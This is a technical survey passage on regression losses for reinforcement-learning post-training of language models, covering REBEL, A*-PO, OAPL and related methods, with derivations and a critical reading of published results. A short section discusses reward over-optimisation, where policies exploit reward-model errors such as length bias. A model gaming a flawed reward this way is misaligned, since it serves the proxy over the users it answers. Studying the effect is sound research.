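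To find the policy that minimises the loss, write s(y) for the log-ratio. We minimise the average of (s − η(r − r̄))² under π_t, subject to the new probabilities adding up to one, which means that the average of e^s under π_t is 1. With κ as the multiplier for that constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

s(y) + κ e^{s(y)} = η ( r(y) − r̄ ).

In the exact update, every response's log-ratio is lowered by the same amount, ln Z. Here the correction κe^s is proportional to how much the response's probability has grown, so it holds back the biggest winners most. The solution uses the Lambert W function, where W(z) is the number w that satisfies we^w = z:

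π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) = W( κ exp( η(r(y) − r̄) ) ) / κ.

W(z) is close to z when z is small and grows only like ln z when z is large. The probabilities of poor responses therefore shrink almost exponentially, as before, but those of very good responses grow roughly in proportion to their reward. In the toy prompt, κ is 0.61, which makes right answers 3.1 times as likely and wrong ones 0.31 times as likely, so the policy solves the problem 77.1 per cent of the time.

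Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, derived this solution and showed that it also maximises the expected reward minus the usual KL penalty and minus a second penalty on the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π/π_t − 1)² under π_t. In the notation used here, the second penalty has weight κ/(2η). Averaging the equation for s over π_t shows that κ equals KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), so this weight grows as the step gets larger.

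The effect is strongest on hard problems. With η = 100, the exact update would raise the success rate on a problem from 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent in one step, whereas the mean-reward solution would raise it to 74 per cent. Both would raise a success rate of 25 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, split the mean-reward loss in a way that makes the comparison with REBEL plain. For one prompt it equals

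Var( (1/η) s − r ) + (1/η²) KL( π_t ‖ π_θ )².

The first term is half of REBEL's expected loss when both responses are on-policy. The second is the square of the average change in the sampled responses' log-probabilities, divided by η². This second term biases the solution, but it also penalises a shared drop in those log-probabilities, which leaves the paired loss unchanged. The mean-reward loss should therefore restrain likelihood displacement, at least on average over a prompt's samples.

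The bias matters less if training takes small steps and moves the anchor after each one. Eight exact steps with η = 0.5 are equivalent to one exact step with η = 4. Eight mean-reward steps with η = 0.5 bring the toy policy to 94.4 per cent, close to the exact 94.8. Huang and colleagues' theory for log-linear policies also relies on small steps and a moving anchor. To get within α of the best reward, their mean-reward algorithm uses an η proportional to √α, and their bound on the number of samples grows as α^(−7/2). Estimating ln Z directly allows a larger η, which improves the bound on gradient steps from α^(−7/2) to α^(−3). But the estimate needs about 1/α responses per prompt, which worsens the bound on samples to α^(−4). Huang and colleagues also prove a similar guarantee for an on-policy version of REBEL, which has no baseline to bias it. These are all upper bounds, so they don't show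 which method needs fewer samples or gradient steps in practice.

With few samples, a biased constant can still be better than a noisy one. Suppose η is 100 and we sample 16 responses to a hard problem, taking the baseline for each from the other 15. If none of the others is right, both methods give a wrong answer a target of 0. If one of them is right, the target becomes −6.7 with the mean reward but −97 with an estimate of ln Z. With the ln Z estimate, a single success among the other samples therefore changes the loss from leaving a wrong answer's probability alone to pushing it towards zero. Xu and colleagues find that a usable estimate of ln Z needs about 1/p responses, where p is the success rate.

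Their experiments agree. They trained two Qwen models on competition mathematics, generating 512 × 16 responses at a time and making 16 updates on each batch. Fitting an estimated ln Z was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much smaller η. The mean-reward loss stayed stable, with these average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
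|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient, one update per batch | 18.5 | not reported |
| Mean-reward regression, best η | 19.6 | 44.0 |

For the 7B model, the three values of η gave 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6, so a lead of one point over the on-policy gradient means little. The practical gain over that method was speed, since the on-policy gradient generated text in small batches and took about 4.5 times as long per token. The lead over GRPO is much larger. But the table doesn't include a paired loss, so we can't tell from it whether the implicit χ² penalty helps or whether avoiding a noisy estimate of ln Z is enough. With η at 50 to 200, as for the 7B model, sixteen small updates are also unlikely to get close to the minimiser that the Lambert formula describes.

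### Estimating the constant before training

A*-PO, which Brantley and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures log-ratios from the initial model π_0 throughout. The constant is then the same at every step, so A*-PO can estimate it once. It is the optimal value of the KL-regularised problem,

V*(x) = β ln E_{y∼π_0} [ exp( r(x,y)/β ) ],

with β = 1/η. The first stage draws N responses to each training prompt from π_0 and replaces the expectation with their average. The second stage samples a single response per prompt from the current policy and takes a few gradient steps on

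( β ln( π_θ(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ) − [ r(x,y) − V̂*(x) ] )².

If V̂* is exact, the minimiser is the fixed-anchor solution, proportional to π_0 exp(r/β). The main experiments sampled N = 8 responses per prompt in advance, and training samples one more each time it visits a prompt. This is fewer in total than REBEL's two per visit only if training visits a prompt more than eight times. The first eight are quick to generate, though, because the first stage computes no gradients and can run in parallel.

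If π_0 is the policy in the toy prompt and β is 0.25, the correct value is again 0.667. With k right answers among eight samples, the estimate is 0.25 ln( 1 + (k/8)(e⁴ − 1) ):

| Right answers out of eight | Probability | Estimate of V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 0.510 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 0.667 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 0.762 |
| 4 or more | 11.4% | 0.831 or more |

The estimate averages 0.598, which is 0.068 too low. Nearly all of that bias comes from the first row, where all eight samples fail; when at least one sample is right, the average is 0.665. On harder problems, most estimates fall in the first row. If π_0 solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, all eight samples fail with a probability of 66 per cent. This is why Brantley and colleagues' guarantee assumes a minimum success rate for every prompt.

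If we minimised the loss fully on samples from π_0, an estimate of zero would hold the toy policy's success rate at 61.1 per cent instead of 94.8. On-policy training is much more forgiving. The gradient for a fresh response is proportional to

( β ln( π_θ(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ) − r(x,y) + V̂*(x) ) ∇ln π_θ(y|x),

so V̂* acts as an ordinary REINFORCE baseline, and an error in it only adds noise. Later steps on the same batch do pick up the bias.

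This also explains why A*-PO can work with two different values of β. Brantley and colleagues estimated V* with β₁ = 0.5 and ran the regression with β₂ = 0.001. Strictly, the constant for the toy prompt should be almost 1 under β₂, but the estimate under β₁ is 0.477. However, β₂ is so small that a log-ratio of 100 changes the residual by only 0.1, so the method is close to REINFORCE with a baseline computed in advance. That baseline approaches the initial model's mean reward as β₁ grows and, for any prompt with at least one correct sample, approaches 1 as β₁ shrinks. Accuracy improved as they lowered β₁ from infinity, until the improvement stopped at 1/8.

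They also varied N from 1 to 32 on the MATH dataset, with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy levelled off at about N = 8. Dropping every prompt whose eight samples were all wrong shortened training by 28 per cent and gave the highest accuracy in that comparison. Dropping these prompts makes sense if the model has no realistic chance of solving them, but the same rule would discard the toy problem one time in ten.

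The fixed anchor has a theoretical drawback. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the initial model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, yet policy-gradient ascent needs exponentially many steps. The average reward rises throughout, but the policy first moves towards good responses and away from the best one, whose probability becomes tiny before it recovers. A KL penalty to the initial model doesn't help, since it has to be weak for the policy to improve much. When A*-PO runs on-policy, its first gradient on each batch has the same expected direction as the gradient in this construction, so the same concern applies. In their analysis, moving the anchor avoids the problem. It is unclear how often real training runs resemble this worst case.

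### Estimating it from a lagged policy

Systems that train reasoning models usually divide the work between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an inference engine, which generates text. The engine's weights are often several updates old. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, build this delay into an algorithm called OAPL. They take the engine's policy π_old as the anchor and minimise

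Another way to handle the normalising constant is to estimate it from G sampled responses y_1, …, y_G and minimise the squared error ( β ln( π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) − [ r(x,y) − V̂*(x) ] )², where V̂*(x) = β ln( (1/G) Σ_i exp( r(x,y_i)/β ) ) is β times the log of the estimated constant.

The sum runs over the G responses the engine generated for that prompt. After every L updates, the algorithm copies the trainer's weights to the engine and clears the stored responses, so each estimate uses samples from one policy. If V* is exact, the minimiser is the mirror-descent update from π_old.

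A policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses, so samples from an older policy need importance weights, the ratios of new to old probability. For whole responses these ratios can become enormous, because small changes per token multiply. Regression doesn't need these weights, because its exact solution makes the residual zero for every response, and the loss is then zero however often each response occurs in the data. We can therefore sample from any distribution that covers the responses we care about.

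This requires the normalising constant to be correct or to cancel, and the network to be able to fit the targets. If either condition fails, the minimiser is a compromise that depends on which responses are most common in the data, and an error in V̂* no longer averages out as it does on-policy. The data must also include the responses that matter, and the concentrability coefficient in REBEL's guarantee measures how well they do.

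Although OAPL is called off-policy, each period between synchronisations amounts to one REBEL iteration with a long inner loop and a different constant. OAPL draws data from π_old, measures log-ratios from π_old, and takes many gradient steps. Its practical advantage is that it uses the inference engine's own log-probabilities in the log-ratio, so the regression treats any mismatch between the engine's software and the trainer's as another difference to correct.

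In the mathematics experiments, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 using OAPL with L = 50 and compared it with importance-weighted GRPO, whose samples were at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of competition problems, both with one attempt per problem and with five or ten. The scores are each run's best accuracy, averaged over three runs. GRPO's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses were, collapsed during training, while OAPL's did not. OAPL also learned stably with L = 100.

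The coding experiment had a much longer delay, of up to about 400 updates. Ritter and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, generated eight responses per prompt, dropped the prompts with no correct response, and trained for a full pass without updating the engine. They then generated new responses to 4,000 prompts and trained for four more passes. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other researchers had trained from the same DeepSeek model with GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 training responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early responses count as half. The comparison favours OAPL a little, because Ritter and colleagues picked the best of four checkpoints on the benchmark itself. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6 per cent and compared against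 their own lower measurement.

These results support regression on stale data, but not this particular constant. In both experiments Ritter and colleagues again used separate values of β for the estimate and for the regression, which the derivation doesn't explain. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, offer an explanation based on the same Lambert equation,

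s(y) + κ e^{s(y)} = η ( r(y) − b ).

A positive κ makes the update more cautious than the exponential of its targets, and a negative κ makes it less cautious. With a single β and a finite group, OAPL's estimate provably gives a negative κ on average. This is because the probabilities implied by the averaged targets sum to less than one, so the policy has to overshoot them.

This is harmless for the toy prompt. With groups of eight, the implied probabilities add up to 0.85, and the minimiser solves the problem 91.9 per cent of the time, still below the exact 94.8 per cent. But for a problem with a success rate of 1 per cent, groups of four and η = 100, the implied probabilities add up to only 0.09, and the equation has no stable solution. Estimating the constant with a larger β lowers b towards the mean reward and makes κ positive again. For the toy prompt, β₁ = 0.5 gives a constant of 0.477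 and, with enough samples, a success rate of 89.2 per cent.

Sakhi and colleagues propose dropping the second β and setting b = r̄ − β, which guarantees that κ is at least 1. In the toy prompt b is 0, so the minimiser reaches only 61.1 per cent. Even when all the responses in a group are wrong, each gets a log-ratio target of +1, and only the requirement that probabilities add up to one works against raising all their probabilities.

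They tested the rule on Qwen3-8B with groups of four. It remained stable for β from 0.1 down to 0.001 and for lags of 32 to 256 updates, whereas OAPL collapsed when β was small and became erratic at long lags. But they ran OAPL with a single β rather than the two that Ritter and colleagues used, and they didn't test the plain mean reward. The experiment is good evidence against the textbook estimate with small groups, but it is still unclear whether the shift by β improves on the Kimi choice.

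Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, has no normalising constant to estimate because the teacher's probabilities are already normalised. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits the student's log-probabilities directly to the teacher's, token by token, using a squared loss softened for large errors and an entropy bonus. When the student trained repeatedly on all earlier responses, its performance levelled off after about 10 batches of new text, compared with more than 40 with one update per batch and no reuse.

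### One constant for every prompt

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) uses a response's win rate against the current policy as the reward and always subtracts one half. A policy's average win rate against itself is one half, so this constant is exactly the mean reward, and SPPO has the same minimiser as the Kimi loss. In the toy prompt, counting ties as half a win, a right answer wins 87.5 per cent of comparisons and a wrong one 37.5 per cent. With η = 8, the targets are again 3 and −1, and the success rate rises to 77.1 per cent, as before. Subtracting a single constant isn't justified in this way for ordinary rewards, because their mean varies from prompt to prompt.

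### Centring the whole group

The last approach returns to cancellation but uses more than two responses. Sample G responses to a prompt, and let s̄ and r̄ be the group's mean log-ratio and mean reward. The loss is

Σ_i ( (1/η)( s_i − s̄ ) − ( r_i − r̄ ) )².

Subtracting the mean removes ln Z, just as pairing does. Up to a constant factor, this is the REBEL loss summed over all pairs in the group. If Δ_i is the residual (1/η)s_i − r_i, then

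Σ_{i<j} ( Δ_i − Δ_j )² = G Σ_i ( Δ_i − Δ̄ )².

A group of eight responses gives 28 comparisons, although they aren't independent. With on-policy samples, the expected loss is (G − 1) times the variance of the residual, so the minimiser is the exact update for any G ≥ 2. An estimate of ln Z becomes exact only as G grows, and the mean reward remains a biased estimate of it however many responses we draw.

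The Kimi loss looks almost the same, but it centres only the rewards. Ritter and colleagues count REBEL and Kimi K2 together as methods that replace V* with a group baseline. That description fits Kimi K2, but in REBEL the constant really does cancel. The difference is visible in the toy prompt, where each solution below comes from fully minimising the loss on samples from π_t:

| Treatment of the constant | Constant used | Success rate after the update |
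|---|---|---|
| Pair or centred group | none | 94.8% |
| OAPL's estimate, one β, groups of eight | varies by group | 91.9% |
| Log-average with β₁ = 0.5, many samples | 0.477 | 89.2% |
| Mean reward, or SPPO's constant | 0.25 | 77.1% |
| Mean reward minus β | 0 | 61.1% |

The exact update is the right target when the rewards are accurate and the network can fit them. When a few samples have to represent the whole distribution, a smaller step may be safer, so a higher success rate isn't necessarily better here.

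Centring doesn't require holding all G responses in memory. The centred residuals sum to zero, so the term in ∇Δ̄ vanishes and the gradient of the loss is 2 Σ_i (Δ_i − Δ̄)∇Δ_i. A first pass can compute the log-probabilities and Δ̄, and a second can accumulate the gradient one response at a time. The same holds for a pair. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2025 algorithm by Bartoldson and colleagues already replaces the log-partition term with a group average and sends no gradient through that average.

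Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, apply centring to models whose log-probabilities are themselves uncertain. A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills in tokens over several steps, often many at a time. The exact probability of a finished response would require a sum over all the ways of filling it in. In its place, the method uses a lower bound on the log-probability, which it estimates by masking random tokens and checking how well the model predicts them. (It shares the abbreviation RSPO with Tang and colleagues' self-play method but is otherwise unrelated.)

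For each response, Yu and colleagues take the difference between this bound under the current model and under a fixed reference model, divide it by the response length, and subtract the group's mean to get a centred score δ̂_i. The update multiplies the gradient of the score by

Ã_i − λ δ̂_i,

where Ã_i is the centred and rescaled reward and λ plays the part of 1/η. As in REBEL, the push stops when δ̂_i reaches its target, here Ã_i/λ, and reverses beyond it.

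Centring cancels any error in the bound that all the responses in a group share, but errors specific to one response remain. To reduce these errors, Yu and colleagues use the same random masks for the current and reference models. They report large gains on planning tasks and results on mathematics competitive with earlier methods for diffusion models. If rescaling Ã_i includes dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, the step size also changes from prompt to prompt. The gap between a right and a wrong answer grows from 1 to 2.3 on the toy problem and to 10 on a problem with a success rate of 1 per cent, so the regression targets are largest where right answers are rarest.

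## Reported results on summarisation and chat

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summarising forum posts and answering chat prompts, using models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. REBEL usually scored higher than the methods they compared it with. The results make it hard to tell how much of this lead comes from the regression loss, because the step size, the training pairs and the distance from the initial model also affected the scores.

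### Summarising Reddit posts

The TL;DR dataset contains Reddit posts and human-written summaries of them. Gao and colleagues started from Pythia models already trained to imitate those summaries, and paired each with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with the human ones on 600 test posts. The table gives averages over three runs. Its last column is the reward score minus 0.05 times the KL divergence, which REBEL, PPO and iterative DPO were all designed to increase (apart from the fixed penalty for unfinished summaries).

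| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward score | KL from initial model | Score − 0.05 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Initial model | 24.9 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.7 | 0.10 | 29.6 | −1.38 |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 1.73 | 29.7 | 0.25 |
| 1.4B | PPO | 51.7 | 1.74 | 29.3 | 0.28 |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1 | 1.84 | 32.6 | 0.21 |
| 2.8B | Initial model | 28.2 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
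| 2.8B | DPO | 53.7 | 2.40 | 64.3 | −0.82 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1 | 2.37 | 28.1 | 0.97 |
| 2.8B | PPO | 67.4 | 2.37 | 27.2 | 1.01 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |

REBEL's win rate is 3.4 points above PPO's for the smaller model and 2.8 points above it for the larger one. Both leads are about two and a half to three standard errors, though this is a rough estimate based on the variation between only three runs. On the penalised score, PPO is slightly ahead at both sizes, but the margins could easily be chance. So REBEL wasn't clearly better at the optimisation problem. It moved further from the initial model, collected more reward, and produced summaries that GPT-4 more often judged better. A PPO run with a weaker KL penalty might have done the same.

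The 2.8B DPO model has a higher reward score than PPO but a win rate 13.7 points lower, so the reward score tracks the win rate only loosely. The win rates are also not corrected for length. In the one GPT-4 verdict that Gao and colleagues print, the human summary loses partly for being "too brief".

At 6.9B, REBEL won 78.1 per cent of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 1.74 across runs. This is roughly level with RLOO using four samples per prompt (77.9) and PPO (77.6). Gao and colleagues copied the RLOO figure from Ahmadian and colleagues, and the PPO figure from a 2024 study of PPO's implementation details. They also copied the figure of 74.2 for RLOO with two samples per prompt, the same number that REBEL uses. The 3.9-point gap between REBEL and two-sample RLOO would be interesting if both numbers came from the same code. Gao and colleagues trained every baseline in the table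 themselves for the two smaller models, but the table has no RLOO result for those models. No outside group appears to have repeated the summarisation comparison with PPO.

### Iterative DPO as a control

PPO has a value network, clipping and a separate advantage for each token, none of which REBEL has. Iterative DPO is much closer to REBEL, so it is a more informative control. It has the same sampling, reward model and number of passes, but uses only the sign of the reward gap.

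REBEL leads by 7.9 points at 1.4B parameters and 7.1 at 2.8B, both more than six standard errors. At 2.8B, the two models ended up almost equally far from the initial model, so a difference in distance can't explain much of the lead. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the size of the reward gap is useful.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because iterative DPO ran with β = 0.05, which corresponds to a REBEL step size of 20, while REBEL used η = 1. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to h, where h is again the difference between the two log-ratios, is proportional to σ(−βh). With β = 0.05, it falls to half its initial size only when h reaches ln 3 / 0.05, or about 22. REBEL's gradient reaches zero when h equals the reward gap, which is far below 22 for most pairs of summaries.

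REBEL therefore gives more weight to pairs with large reward gaps, and it stops widening the probability gap between the two responses much sooner. Either difference could explain the higher win rate. Running REBEL with a very large η would keep the weighting but remove the stopping point, and running iterative DPO with β = 1 would constrain its policy more strongly. Gao and colleagues report neither experiment for summarisation.

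### The step-size ablation

They did vary η for the 2.8B model over a narrower range:

| η | Win rate | Reward score | KL from initial model | Score − 0.05 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55.5 | 1.37 | 10.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 59.9 | 1.60 | 14.2 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 62.5 | 1.76 | 16.9 | 0.92 |

The KL falls from 29.0 to 16.9 at η = 2, which is odd. Doubling η doubles the target for every pair, so I would expect the policy to move at least as far from the initial model.

 

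The η = 1 row repeats the three-run average from the main results, while the other rows have no reported spread. An unstable run, or one that made less progress for another reason, could produce this pattern.

When the rows are sorted by KL, the win rate rises with distance from the initial model, regardless of η, and the penalised score hardly changes. The ablation may therefore mostly show how far each run moved from the initial model. It also allows a rough comparison at equal KL. Linear interpolation between REBEL's two nearest points gives a win rate of about 69 per cent at PPO's KL of 27.2, which reduces REBEL's lead over PPO from 2.8 points to 1.7. The same adjustment reduces its lead over iterative DPO from 7.1 points to 6.5.

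REBEL's results depend heavily on the choice of η. With η at 0.7 or 2, it would have done worse than PPO and slightly worse than iterative DPO. Gao and colleagues argue that REBEL is easier to tune than PPO because η is the only parameter it adds, which may still be true.

### Chat models

For the first chat experiment, Gao and colleagues used REBEL with η = 1 to train the last four layers of OpenChat-3.5, using the same prompts and reward model as Starling-LM-7B-alpha. Starling's developers had used APA, which also fits log-ratios with a squared loss but uses estimated advantages instead of pairs of responses. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, REBEL scored 8.06, APA 7.43 and the original OpenChat-3.5 7.69.

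AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. After correction for answer length, REBEL's win rate was 17.3 per cent and APA's was 14.7 per cent, but without the correction APA led by 14.2 per cent to 12.8. The APA scores come from the released Starling model, which Gao and colleagues didn't retrain, so other differences between the two training runs could also have affected the results.

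The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the UltraFeedback prompts and the ArmoRM reward model. For each of roughly 64,000 prompts, the current policy generated five responses, and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards formed the training pair. DPO trained on the same pairs as REBEL's first iteration. Arena Hard is a further set of difficult user requests.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena Hard | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
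|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 8.10 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 8.11 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, iteration 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 8.13 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, iteration 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 | 8.07 | 50.3 |
| REBEL, iteration 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 | 8.01 | 49.8 |

After one iteration, REBEL is 3.4 points ahead of DPO on the length-corrected win rate and almost level on everything else. The most likely explanation is that REBEL's answers were shorter and won about as often. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the lead is at best weak evidence that REBEL is better on this measure.

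The choice of training pairs mattered much more than the choice of loss. Gao and colleagues cite a length-corrected win rate of about 28 per cent for DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original preference labels. Training on fresh responses scored by ArmoRM raised that to 44.9 per cent. One version of their paper gives 30.1 per cent for REBEL in its introduction, presumably from an earlier recipe.

Further iterations raised scores on AlpacaEval but lowered them on other benchmarks, with Arena Hard falling from 34.5 to 30.0. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to the training prompts, which every iteration reused. If the model had instead learned to exploit errors in the reward model, ArmoRM, the results would look much the same. In the second iteration, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 6.7 points before correcting for length but only 1.7 after, so the answers probably became longer.

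### Why best-of-five pairs help

Pairing the best and worst of five responses widens the reward gap. If scores for a prompt are normally distributed, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of five differ by 2.3. But the policy has to write five responses for every pair, three of which go unused.

A wider gap in scores also makes the order of the two responses more reliable. If half the variance in scores is real quality and half is independent error, the higher-scoring of two random responses is truly better 75 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring of five responses is truly better than the lowest-scoring about 92 per cent of the time.

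Best-of-five pairing removes most of the ranking errors that would affect DPO, but it doesn't make the size of the gap more accurate. Under these assumptions, half of any observed gap is error on average, so REBEL's target is about twice the true difference however we choose the pair. This may be part of why DPO came so close to REBEL on the Llama-3 pairs.

### What a very large step size does

Gao and colleagues write that η = 1 gave the best results in all their experiments, but their Llama-3 settings used an η of 1,000,000, then 10,000, then 100. The target for h is η times the reward gap Δr, so a value of η is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 100 and multiplying η by 100 leaves the solution unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not normalise ArmoRM's scores, and a reward model with a narrow range of scores needs a larger η than one whose scores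 run from −7 to 7, as they did for the human summaries in the TL;DR validation set.

Scale alone can't justify a million, however. The push on a pair is proportional to 1 − h/(ηΔr), the share of the target still to go. For a reward gap of 0.05, chosen for illustration, the three iterations compare as follows:

| Iteration | η | Target for h | Push remaining when h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99.99% |
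| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | none |

The policy cannot reach a log-ratio difference of 50,000, so the first iteration amounts to a policy gradient repeated on old samples. AdamW cancels the gradient's tiny factor of 2/η, unless the gradients become as small as the constant in AdamW's denominator. Nothing in the loss then stops the policy from pushing the worst response's probability towards zero, whereas DPO's push weakens as h grows. The KL penalty to the initial model was also switched off (γ = 0).

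The optimiser's settings had to limit how much the model changed. One pass over 64,000 prompts in batches of 128 takes 500 steps. With a learning rate that warms up to a peak of 0.0000003 and then decays, AdamW can move each weight by only about 0.00008 in total. That was evidently enough to change the model's behaviour, and the limit kept the run from collapsing.

In the first iteration, neither REBEL nor DPO was fitting a reachable target, but REBEL weighted pairs by the size of their reward gap, while DPO started with equal weights. REBEL's 3.4-point lead over DPO is therefore at most evidence for weighting by reward, and little evidence for regression. The Arena Hard score was also highest in this iteration, and had already fallen before the iteration in which η = 100 made the targets reachable. Because η, the data and the starting policy all changed between iterations, we can't tell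 which of them caused the decline.

### Squared and logistic losses

Gao and colleagues left open whether another loss would work better than squared error. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) places DPO and IPO in one family, with DPO applying a logistic loss and IPO a squared loss to the same log-ratio difference. In one comparison of the two in *BPO* (2025), the squared loss did slightly better, at 43.1 per cent against 41.0. Both methods use only which response in a pair won, not by how much, so comparing them doesn't test REBEL's use of reward gaps.

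*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test by comparing squared and logistic losses that both use the reward gap. The logistic version turns the scaled reward gap b and the scaled log-ratio difference a into probabilities, σ(b) and σ(a), and penalises the KL divergence between them. Its slope with respect to a is σ(a) − σ(b), so it reaches its minimum at a = b, as the squared loss does. The two losses differ in how strongly they push a towards b. At the start, when a is 0, reward gaps of 3 and 10 produce pushes of 3 and 10 under the squared loss but 0.45 and 0.50 under the logistic one, so a few extreme gaps can't dominate the logistic update.

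Sun and colleagues treated the scores of a large reward model as ground truth. They used these scores to label responses from Llama-3 models, and then to measure how often the trained models beat their starting point. This tests how well each loss optimises a given reward, separately from any errors in the reward. The table shows win rates on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. The fixed pairs use two responses per prompt, and the fresh responses use four.

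| Model and data | DPO | Logistic, with reward gaps | Squared, with reward gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, fixed pairs | 70.5 | 69.1 | 63.3 |
| 70B, fixed pairs | 81.7 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| 8B, fresh responses | not applicable | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| 70B, fresh responses | not applicable | 85.7 | 78.5 |

The fixed pairs came from the initial model, which also served as the reference for the log-ratios, so the squared loss here amounts to one long REBEL iteration. With tuned settings for each method, it scored 7 points lower than DPO at 8B and almost 10 points lower at 70B. The logistic loss with reward gaps did about as well as DPO at 8B and a little worse at 70B. In this setting, using the size of the reward gap brought no clear benefit, and squaring the error hurt performance.

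With fresh responses, each batch gets one gradient step, and Sun and colleagues show that the squared loss is then equivalent to RLOO, so those rows give little evidence about REBEL's repeated passes over a batch. One RLOO run became unstable partway through, while all the logistic runs stayed stable.

These results are hard to reconcile with REBEL's 7-point lead over iterative DPO in summarisation. The summarisation runs drew new pairs at every iteration, which limits the damage from a badly fitted batch, and iterative DPO used a single, fairly small β. The Llama-3 chat result conflicts less, because an η of a million made the squared loss almost linear. The logistic loss with reward gaps would be a natural replacement for the squared loss in REBEL, because Z(x) still cancels and the exact solution is the same.

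Sun and colleagues' results support one part of REBEL's design, resetting the reference model to the latest policy. When they did this and trained again, performance kept improving, and after three rounds the 70B model won 93.8 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval prompts. They used the logistic loss, and their reward was correct by definition, so over-optimisation could not appear.

### When the size of the reward is wrong

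Reward models make errors in practice. To measure how much this matters, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the judge's preferences and optimised that instead. The 8B model's win rate fell from about 78 to 57 per cent with either loss, well below the 70.5 per cent that DPO reached directly from labelled pairs. During training, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's true score fell, an effect known as *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

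REBEL is sensitive to errors in the size of reward differences, as well as errors in how responses are ranked. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every extra token, and one response is 100 tokens longer than another of equal quality. With η = 1, the target for their log-ratio difference is wrong by 1. Each iteration starts from the updated policy, so the error grows by 1 each time. If every fit is exact, the probability of the longer response relative to the shorter one grows by a factor of about 22,000 in ten iterations. A KL penalty with γ = 0.05 would eventually stop the drift, but only at a log-ratio difference of 20.

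A learned reward can still be safer than raw preference labels. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) applied the same squared loss to fixed pairs, with log-ratios measured from the initial model. They relabelled TL;DR pairs with an "oracle" reward model, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 per cent. They trained a reward model on each set to provide the regression targets and used the oracle to score the resulting policies.

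Regression beat both DPO and IPO when shorter summaries won at least as often as longer ones, and also when longer summaries won more than 60 per cent of the time. IPO also uses a squared loss, so regression's advantage on these artificially biased datasets must come from the reward model's graded targets and not from the squared error. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons with no artificial bias, the regression model and DPO each won 48.2 per cent of their direct comparisons, and the rest were ties.

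Fisch and colleagues also trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases, then trained the policy to fit whichever one it matched best, with a penalty for moving away from the initial model. This ensemble was generally the strongest method when shorter summaries won more often. It worked because its reward models differed in how they scored length, which was the biased feature. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model did not help, so the approach requires some idea in advance of what the reward model gets wrong.

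In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2025) make REBEL's loss more robust by minimising, at each iteration, the squared error under the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. They report that their methods beat both ordinary and robust baselines when the mix of preferences changes between training and testing. With KL as the distance, the worst case gives extra weight to the pairs with the largest losses. This helps if those pairs represent users whom the data underrepresents, but hurts if their losses are large because the reward model has scored them wrongly. The analysis also assumes that errors in the reward gap average out to zero, and a consistent preference for longer answers would violate this assumption.

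## How sample-efficient the method is

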